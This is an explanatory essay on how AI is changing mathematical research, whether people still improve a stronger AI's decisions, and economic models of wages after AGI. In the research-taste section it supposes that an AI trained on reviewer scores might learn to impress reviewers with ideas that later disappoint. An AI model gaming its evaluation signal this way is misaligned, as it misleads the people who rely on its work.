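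In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) published such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model 6.2 Astra). Their own work was to verify the result, then simplify and clarify it.

The other case is the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI released an AI proof of it in October, along with several hundred other results. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), no human seemed to understand the proof yet.

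| | Minimum spanning tree | Unique Games Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Who posed the problem | Computer scientists, decades ago | Subhash Khot |
| Who had the main ideas | AI | AI |
| Who checked the proof | Khanna, Putterman and Song | A computer, using Lean |
| Who made it clear to others | Khanna, Putterman and Song | Nobody by 7 October |

Some researchers hand less of the work to AI. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a November paper on a related network problem, credits AI only with help on some of the proofs and the writing.

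People posed both problems in the table, but this is weak evidence about whether AI could have posed them. A problem becomes famous because people decide it matters, and AI companies get the most attention for solving famous ones. Anthropic and OpenAI even released proofs of the same conjecture on the same day, 23 November. If an AI posed an excellent new problem, few people would notice, because nobody would know yet that the answer mattered.

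The spanning-tree problem also shows that outsiders can find it hard to see why a question is worth asking. The best earlier method without random choices was slower than the ideal only by a factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. A method that did make random choices had already reached the ideal speed. The open question was whether reaching that speed required randomness, which matters a great deal to theorists but very little to telephone companies. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent about two years on the question.

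Finding a long proof requires some taste, because it involves choosing many smaller questions. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem directly looks for an intermediate statement that would help, and may have to invent new objects to state it. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a new kind of code that Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, called "alien craziness". Moshkovitz thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. AI can thus find useful smaller questions, at least when it has a theorem to prove. The theorem gives it a way to judge those choices, which a researcher deciding what theorem to prove doesn't have.

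Tao (2026), a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wrote in September that a promising problem is now the "scarce and precious resource". Difficulty used to help mathematicians recognise such problems, since one just beyond existing methods might force someone to invent a better method. According to Tao, AI has evened out the difficulty of problems in many areas, and nobody knows where its limits lie, partly because companies don't publish their failures. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep their best questions secret.

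Good questions are valuable because they are scarce, but people won't necessarily be the ones who come up with them. People may also be getting worse at judging which questions are worth pursuing, if AI has removed some of the signs they used to recognise a promising problem.

### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Three days after that post, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, this was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI solution that nobody has understood isn't a sign of progress in the same way. Similarly, exam marks would stop measuring what pupils had learned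 if pupils could get the answers without studying.

The medallists add that years of training also teach people to come up with new questions, and that this benefit may disappear if AI produces the results directly. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11, starting by writing down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. Gowers found that taking differences repeatedly also leads to a constant for squares and higher powers. This didn't prove the theorem, but it made a later lesson on the subject much easier to understand. A child who asked an AI for the proof would have missed that benefit.

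Gowers nevertheless declined to sign, because some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others seek understanding mainly to solve problems, and he thinks neither attitude is wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), objects that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and groups of mathematicians could interpret AI's proofs as they do these.

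The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This is a good reason for people to keep learning mathematics, but it doesn't give them a lasting advantage over AI. If good questions come from understanding, an AI that understood a subject better than anyone else should also ask better questions about it.

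Some mathematicians expect that people will still choose the questions. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, think the profession will care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, judgement and vision. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and wants them to decide what to make happen. If an interesting question is one that interests people, then people are the authority on which questions are interesting, but knowing what interests you doesn't take much skill. In medicine, a good question is one whose answer helps patients, and AI could be better than people at finding such questions, whether or not they interest anyone.

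### Whether research taste can be trained

AI can practise proving theorems quickly because a computer can check its attempts. But it may take twenty years to find out whether a research question was worth pursuing, and AI would learn very slowly if it had to wait for those results. To train research taste, developers need an earlier signal that predicts whether a question will turn out to be worthwhile.

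Reviewers' scores are available early, but they are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. This unreliability matters more when an AI generates thousands of ideas, because the highest scores are often the most inflated. If half of the variation reflects merit, an idea that scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points better than average. An AI trained on these scores might learn to impress reviewers with ideas that disappoint when someone tries them, as the AI-generated ideas did in 2025.

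AI reviewers would be cheaper than human ones. Kirgis and colleagues think an AI that could reliably judge research might drive rapid progress, because another AI could learn from its verdicts by trial and error. The AI reviewer in their experiment was right to keep rejecting the agents' two papers, but since both were bad, the experiment doesn't show whether it could recognize a good one. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that AI reviews also put too much weight on technical correctness and too little on novelty.

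Trying out an idea gives a better signal of whether it is worth pursuing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists two unsolved problems: predicting an experiment's results and using actual results to improve the next idea. AI can run many small machine learning experiments in a day, but a single social policy trial can take a year or more. Quick experiments also favour questions whose answers are useful soon. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries before it became a basis of modern encryption, and a system that learned from results after one year would have abandoned it.

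Developers could also train a model only on text from before 2000, ask it which open questions were most promising, and score its answers by what happened next. This would immediately give them thousands of known outcomes to train it with. But the record mostly covers questions that people chose to pursue, and nobody knows what they would have discovered by pursuing the others. The model might learn to choose well among people's questions without learning to ask new ones. It might also learn to prefer problems that were valuable because people found them hard, and that difficulty may no longer be a good guide to value.

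People also get few chances to learn whether a question was worth pursuing. A scientist who takes up a major question every four years will try about ten in a forty-year career, and may not live to see how some of them turn out. So human taste must also depend on earlier signals, such as a teacher's reaction, a surprising measurement or the history of the field. An AI could learn from far more projects than any one scientist sees.

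Developers also may not need to understand taste before they can train it. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models learned to do this without the group's insights. Developers can probably train research taste to some extent in the same way, first in fields where experiments are quick and last in fields where researchers take decades to agree on which questions mattered.

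### A test that would settle the matter

A research funder could compare how well people and AI choose research questions. Leading scientists and an AI would each propose the same number of research programmes in a field, choosing their own questions within the same budget. An editor would rewrite the proposals in a single style. Teams with the same tools would then carry them out without knowing who had proposed them. Fifteen years later, judges who also didn't know would decide which programmes had led to something important.

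The test would have to be large, because most programmes lead to nothing remarkable. If one in ten of the scientists' programmes produced an important result and one in five of the AI's did, the funder would need about 200 programmes on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The judges might also prefer questions that appeal to people, so the funder could decide in advance to count some results that don't depend on anyone's taste, such as treatments that work.

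By the time the judges met, the AI would be fifteen years out of date. The funder could get an earlier answer by running a second test in machine learning and judging the results after two years. If AI won the two-year test but lost the fifteen-year one, people would still have an advantage in choosing questions whose value takes a long time to show. If it won both, scientists could keep choosing questions for their own satisfaction, but anyone who mainly wanted discoveries would do better to let the AI choose.

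## Whether people improve the work of a stronger AI

Someone who is worse than an AI at a task can still improve its work by knowing or noticing something it misses. For example, an AI that chose research questions better than any scientist might choose even better ones with a scientist's advice. Statistics shows when a weaker judge can help a stronger one, and experiments have tested whether people do so in practice.

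### Combining two estimates

Suppose an AI and an experienced manager each forecast how many patients a hospital will admit next week, and neither is consistently too high or too low. The variance of their errors, which is then the average squared error, is 1 for the AI and 4 for the manager, so the manager's errors are typically twice as large. If the errors are independent, the manager will sometimes be too high when the AI is too low, and averaging the two forecasts will then cancel part of the error.

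The best average weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its variance, which here means 80% for the AI and 20% for the manager. The variance of the combined forecast is

0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8

This is 20% lower than the AI's variance, so the hospital should give the manager's forecast some weight, but less than the AI's. If it weighted the two forecasts equally, the variance would be 1.25, which is worse than using the AI's forecast alone.

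The errors may not be independent, since the manager and the AI have probably both learned from the same admission records. If A and P are the variances of the AI and the person, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the lowest variance that any weighted average can reach is

AP(1 − ρ²) / (A + P − 2ρ√(AP))

With variances of 1 and 4, this equals 1 when the correlation ρ is 0.5, so the manager's forecast adds nothing. At a higher correlation, the hospital could gain only by giving the manager's forecast a negative weight, which means adjusting the AI's forecast away from the manager's.

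The conditions become much stricter if the manager's errors are typically ten times as large as the AI's, which means a variance of 100:

| | Manager's variance is 4 | Manager's variance is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight for the manager | 20% | 1% |
| Variance with the best weights | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Variance with equal weights | 1.25 | 25.25 |
| Weight above which the manager does harm | 40% | 2% |
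| Correlation at which the gain disappears | 0.5 | 0.1 |

All rows except the last assume independent errors. Whether a weaker judge helps therefore depends on how independent the errors are, whether someone weights the two opinions correctly, and how large the gap in ability is. If AI keeps improving and people don't, the possible gain shrinks and people have less room to misjudge how much to trust themselves.

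### Experiments with people and AI

Human–AI synergy means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

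The outcome depended heavily on which one that was. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
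| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own opinion. If so, people would be worst at using AI's advice in the scenario where AI surpasses them in every domain.

Creating something, such as a text or an image, gave better results than choosing among fixed options (g = 0.19 compared with −0.27). The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Creative work may be easier to share, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine detail. But these experiments are from before mid-2023, and AI can now supply many of the ideas too.

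Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, and argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session without practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which they found out whether their answers were right. Synergy tended to be positive with such feedback (g = 0.12) and negative without it (g = −0.17), but neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

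Feedback may also do more to stop people from worsening a stronger AI's work than to help them improve it. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Someone who always followed the AI would do only as well as it did.

Berger and colleagues also note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically, using a formula to set the weights. This suggests that people often know something the AI doesn't, but use it badly when they have to weigh it against the AI's advice themselves.

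In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

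The radiologists had something to contribute, because they read the X-rays better when they saw the patient's history, which the AI didn't have. But Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct their mistakes in using the AI, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rarely to both.

### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Language models have produced similar results in medicine. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 50 doctors worked through complicated diagnostic cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little. They may have left out facts the model needed, but *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* makes this less likely. It analysed chat records from two trials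 and found that doctors who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who summarised it or asked short questions.

AI has helped doctors more in other trials. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that 92 doctors scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about patient care with GPT-4, though they took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), neither trial showed that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

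In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology a total of 736 multiple-choice questions. Each doctor answered, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that a doctor who always accepted the AI's answer would have been right about 87.5% of the time.

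In 48 cases the doctor started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. In another 171 cases the doctor started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, and the doctor kept the wrong answer in 61. The doctors therefore rejected correct advice about twice as many times as they prevented the AI's mistakes. They were also bad at noticing AI mistakes that looked well supported. When they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer 35% of the time, compared with 92% when they thought none did.

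A reviewer who improves an AI's decisions can start making them worse as the AI gets better, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of an AI's mistakes but also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 80 and adds 45, a net gain of 35 right answers. If a better AI makes only 10 mistakes, the same reviewer corrects 8 and adds about 50. To improve the better AI's decisions, the reviewer would have to change fewer than 1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

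Even so, doctors may notice things that a strong AI misses. In the current version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real questions from general doctors to specialists. Some had help from GPT-5.4. The scoring penalised both harmful recommendations and omissions, and counted more dangerous errors more heavily. Doctors with AI did better than doctors without it but scored below leading models working alone, partly because they left out many of the AI's good suggestions. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to these doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the AI's advice alone.

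This is good evidence that the doctors and the AI made different mistakes. It is weaker evidence that a hospital needs the doctors, because the comparison is with GPT-5.4 as the doctors used it, in conversations that averaged fewer than two exchanges. A second AI might also catch the first one's mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, provided a strong model did the final review.

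A second AI can be more useful than a person even if its errors are less independent of the first AI's. In the hospital example, a second AI with a variance of 1 would reduce the variance of the combined forecast to 0.75, even if its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first AI's. The manager's forecast reduced it only to 0.8, although its errors were completely independent. Using all three forecasts would reduce it to about 0.63, so the manager would still be worth consulting if that took little time.

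For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), doctors wrote answers to health questions, and OpenAI scored them against criteria that doctors had drawn up. When doctors started from answers by September 2024 models, they improved on them, but they did not improve on answers by April 2025 models. This suggests that, after about seven months of progress in AI, doctors could no longer improve the models' written answers. Doctors don't normally write long replies in a chat window, however, so the test may understate what they would add for a patient they could examine.

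### Human–machine chess teams

Chess players have a longer history of working with machines that were overtaking them. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov's advantage in calculation counted for much less when both players had machines to calculate for them.

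An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than strength at chess. The amateurs were skilled at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at comparing the results. People could therefore still improve a machine's play for at least eight years after a machine beat the world champion.

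Later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move. Its international federation allows computer assistance, and nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. If some players could add much to their programs, they would probably beat those who couldn't. But the draws don't prove that people add nothing, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play. When play is already close to perfect, even a player who slightly improved on the program's moves would rarely win.

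In chess, people could still improve a program's play after programs had surpassed them, but their contribution then shrank until it was barely detectable in results. Chess is a poor guide to how long this would take in other fields. A chess program needs no information beyond the position on the board, while an AI that manages a company may depend on information that people mention only in casual conversation. Science and business may also have no ceiling near current performance, so small improvements would still be valuable.

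### Why long projects still need people

Software development seems to contradict the medical trials. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a new model, found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. It also found that people remained involved, though AI was taking over some of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

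The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a person can add nothing to any single decision and still be needed in a long project. Suppose a project has 100 steps and, as in the O-ring model, one mistake ruins it. An AI gets each step right 99% of the time and a person only 95%, so the AI should do every step. But the AI completes the project only 36.6% of the time (0.99^100).

Now suppose the person looks at the results after every 20 steps and has the AI redo those steps once if something has gone wrong. If the person can always recognise a bad result, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance of success rises to 84.5%. The benefit shrinks as the AI improves:

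| AI's accuracy at each step | AI alone succeeds | With a person checking | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 84.5% | 47.9 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 99.8% | 9.3 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

This works only for results that are easier to check than to produce. The AI could also do the checking, in which case the person would add little even on long projects.

People may also have information or authority that the AI lacks. An engineer may know that the company dropped a product yesterday, or may have to approve a change before customers receive it. In other cases the person corrects the AI's poor judgment about what to pursue. An experienced researcher could have kept Kirgis and colleagues' agents from giving up their most ambitious aims so soon. Experiments on single decisions can't detect these contributions. Vaccaro and colleagues needed results for the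 person and the AI each working alone, so they also had to leave out tasks that either could do only with the other's help.

OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) looked at tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents and that would take a person four to eight hours. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

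These companies' figures may soon be out of date. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports on an interview, published on 29 November, with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is consistent with the October report, since AI can speed up research a great deal while people still steer most of the work, but it suggests that the balance between people and AI is changing.

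### How to tell whether the human contribution is ending

The share of work that involves a person is a poor measure of what people contribute. An engineer telling an agent to carry on may count as one intervention, the same as an engineer noticing that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing. The share could stay at 88% because company rules require human approval, even if the approvals made no difference. It could also fall if companies found it too expensive to keep checks that prevented serious mistakes.

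A company could measure people's contribution directly by choosing some projects at random for AI to finish alone and letting people steer the rest. Judges would compare the results without knowing which were which. A third group of projects, steered by a different company's AI, would show whether people did better than their most likely replacement. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the human contribution was shrinking. HealthBench provides two data points on such a trend for single written answers. Google's 88% figure can't show the trend for long projects because it doesn't compare results with and without people.

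People would be becoming unnecessary only if the difference between how well AI does with people and how well it does alone was falling towards zero on projects of every length, including the longest anyone attempts. A decline at one length wouldn't be enough to show this, because once AI can do four-hour tasks reliably, people give it week-long ones and find that it needs help again. An AI would meet the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues considered if the difference reached zero at every length.

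Companies may need far less human work well before that happens. If an agent needs help once every four hours now and once every 160 hours later, each intervention covers forty times as much work. The company would need the same number of interventions only if it ran forty times as much AI. The amount of AI work is growing. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many.

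## Whether the work left to people would pay enough to live on

A company that runs far more AI may still need only a few people to direct it, and everyone else would have to find other work. Comparative advantage suggests they could find some, but it doesn't imply that the pay would cover food and rent. Horses are the usual example, because they could still do useful work after it was no longer worth enough to cover their upkeep.

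### Why horses lost their place

When motor vehicles arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed. Noah Smith explains in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that horses and vehicles competed for scarce resources. Horses needed stables on urban land and people to raise and look after them, and both the land and the people's time had become more valuable in other uses. Feed was less of a problem, because calories were getting cheaper.

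Suppose lorries pushed down the price of haulage until a horse earned its owner $10 a week but its upkeep cost $12. The horse could still pull a cart and customers would still have coal to move, but the owner would lose money by keeping it. For a person, the equivalent of upkeep is the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which someone can stay alive.

Tabarrok (2025) replies in *What About The Horses?* that people differ from horses in several ways. Engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did, so horses had nothing to specialise in. AI's lead over people varies much more from task to task. If one AI could do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people could do the economics and free the AI to write programs. People can also use new technology, as a farmer drives a tractor, and they can own the machines and spend the profits on things that other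 people make.

The point about uneven leads is the weakest. Engines weren't equally far ahead of horses at everything either, since horses could graze, reproduce and find their own way home, but a haulage firm only had to compare the cost of moving a load. Tabarrok also accepts that people could produce more and still earn less, if AI made their products so plentiful that prices fell. Ownership is a more important difference, because people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies whose machines replace them. But dividends aren't wages, so ownership doesn't show that people could live on what their work pays.

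### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AGI would affect wages like an enormous increase in the number of workers. (Barnett's AGI can replace people in all work, including physical work.) The argument starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, and K is capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b, both between 0 and 1, measure how strongly output responds to more labour and more capital. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is

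wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows. AGI adds to L, and Barnett thinks L could grow much faster than people can build other capital. Doubling the American railway network would be a huge task, while the world's supply of compute doubles every few years.

More capital would raise wages again, but some resources, such as land, stay fixed however much anyone invests. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3, and land has an exponent of 0.1. If technology stays the same, the effect on wages is:

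| What grows 100-fold | New wage as a share of the old one |
|---|---|
| Labour | 16% |
| Labour and capital | 63% |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% |

The fall in the middle row is an example of decreasing returns to scale, which means that multiplying labour and capital by some number multiplies output by less than that number. Better technology could make up for the fall. In this example, a 58% improvement in A would bring the wage back to its old level.

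Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not for ever, because physics limits productivity. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AGI would lower wages, much as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

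Hunger used to set a floor on wages, because when they fell below subsistence, workers died and employers had to pay more for those who were left. With AGI, the floor would be the cost of running a machine that does the same job. A human body uses about 100 watts. If an AGI could do the job on 10 watts, competition could push the wage down to the price of 10 watts. That would buy only a tenth of the energy a person needs, and less if the energy had to come as food, which costs more.

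Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These odds allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AGI with management. The equation contains no dates, so the odds don't follow from it. The limits of physics also give little support to the odds for 2125, because a century of 1% growth would raise productivity only 2.7-fold. For wages to fall that far by then, AGI would have to multiply much faster than technology improved, or use up most of the possible improvements within decades.

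### When more machines raise wages

One objection to Barnett is that AI is a kind of machine, so it should count as capital, and more capital has gone with higher wages for two centuries. But Trammell treats robots as capital and finds that full automation could still lower wages. The result depends on returns to scale and on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people:

| Effect of doubling labour and capital | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
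|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

In both columns, machines can produce everything without people. In the left-hand column, a person still adds more when there are more machines. One of Trammell's examples, slightly simplified, is

Y = (√M + √H)²

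where M is the work of machines and H is the work of people. With one unit of human work and 100 of machine work, output is 121 and the wage is 11, or 9% of output. With 10,000 units of machine work, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101, or 1% of output. The wage has risen ninefold while labour's share of income has fallen from 9% to 1%, so a shrinking share doesn't by itself mean that workers are getting poorer.

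Barnett's argument belongs in the top right-hand cell. In a comment on Trammell's essay, Barnett said the two had reached almost the same conditions, but they weigh those conditions differently. Trammell thinks scarce natural resources do little to constrain today's economy, since only a small share of output is spent on them.

But Trammell sees another danger, which isn't in the table because the table makes no distinction between kinds of capital. If robots that work alone improve faster than tools that help people, investors will move money from the tools to the robots. For example, a restaurant chain might build automated kitchens and stop replacing its cooks' ovens, and the cooks would then produce less. Wages could fall this way even if substitution were imperfect and output doubled whenever labour and capital both doubled. Trammell wrote that this might make the overall outlook for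 wages worse than Barnett thinks.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo uses a different model and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. The model separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science, while his examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

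As compute grows, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds in which people have a comparative advantage, though people may do some of it too. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people grew all the food. If compute then grew a thousandfold, the economy would have a thousand times as much energy but no more food. An extra meal would become so valuable that some of the compute would be better used for farming. In trade theory, the same thing happens when a very large country trades with a small one. The small country can't supply all that the large one wants of either good, so the large country makes both and its costs set their prices.

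Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the cost of compute sets wages in the same way. An employer who hires a person saves the compute that would have done the job, and won't pay more than that compute is worth:

highest possible wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

People therefore earn most by doing whatever would take AI the most compute. AI needs hardly any compute for arithmetic, so if talking to anxious clients would take it a lot, an accountant would earn more by talking to clients and leaving the arithmetic to AI.

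People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than the cap. The work stays with people only because so many are available to do it, at such low pay, that using AI instead would waste compute.

The cap doesn't rise as the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. This could take decades. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. At the lowest estimate, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of all the computers. Compute would have to grow about 800,000-fold before people supplied only 1% of the total, and in the model labour's share of income could then be at most 1%. In Restrepo's figures, compute grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that rate, people would supply only 1% of the total by the mid-2050s, or by around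 2070 with the highest estimate for the brain.

### Why average wages would rise in the model

In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than they were before AGI, even though labour's share of income vanishes. Suppose 1,000 workers moved to an island, used no AI, and produced what they produced before AGI, worth, say, $50,000 each. Their move would increase total output if they had been adding less than that to the AGI economy. But the model assumes that competition has already made output as large as possible, so they must have been adding at least $50,000 each. Workers in the model earn what they add, so their average wage is at least $50,000.

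The proof covers only the average, so some workers could lose a great deal. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, rather than with today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would make workers better off, because wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They add that if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, workers might not receive the full value of what they add.

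The islanders would also need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the economy depends on other finite resources, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that total income from everything except compute, which includes rents as well as wages, would still rise. That would help people who own land but not those who rent their homes and own nothing.

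In Restrepo's model, total wages rise smoothly if a shortage of compute holds back automation. If compute is plentiful and the lack of better algorithms holds it back, wages can drop suddenly. Translators might charge high fees for the last kind of text that AI handles badly, until a better algorithm cuts their pay to the cost of the compute that could replace them.

### The wage cap in dollars

The formula for the cap is easy to apply but gives very uncertain answers. Suppose renting enough chips to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second costs $2 an hour, a round number for illustration. The middle column below gives the highest hourly wage at that price, and the other columns give it if compute costs a tenth as much or ten times as much.

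| Operations per second needed to replace the worker | At $0.20 | At $2 | At $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | $0.20 | $2 | $20 |
| 10¹⁶ | $2 | $20 | $200 |
| 10¹⁸ | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

At the middle price, the cap on salaries could be too low to live on or as high as $4 million a year, depending on which estimate of the brain's capacity is right. The brain may also be a poor guide to how much compute a job needs. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the operations a brain uses, and AI might be able to use similar shortcuts in law or medicine.

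The cap would also change over time. Genewein and colleagues estimated that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If the cost of replacing a worker fell at that rate, a cap of $2,000 an hour would drop to about $2 in five years. But AGI could also make compute more expensive, at least for a while. If chips that rented for $2 an hour could do legal work worth $100 an hour, law firms would bid up the rent, and the cap would rise with it until manufacturers had made many more chips.

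The dollar amounts also don't measure how well people would live. If Restrepo's assumptions hold, average wages must buy at least as much as they did before AGI. The average wage could then fall to 20 cents an hour only if prices fell so far that 20 cents bought at least as much as an hour's average pay did before AGI. If 20 cents bought only what it buys today, something other than compute and skill would have to be scarce.

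### Work that compute can't replace

The cap applies only if some amount of compute can replace the worker, and one might object that no machine can replace a human therapist. Restrepo answers that "quantity has a quality all its own". He doubts that many people would still insist on a human if an AI matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. If the human touch is hard to make up for, the AI needs more compute to be as valuable, which raises the therapist's cap without removing it.

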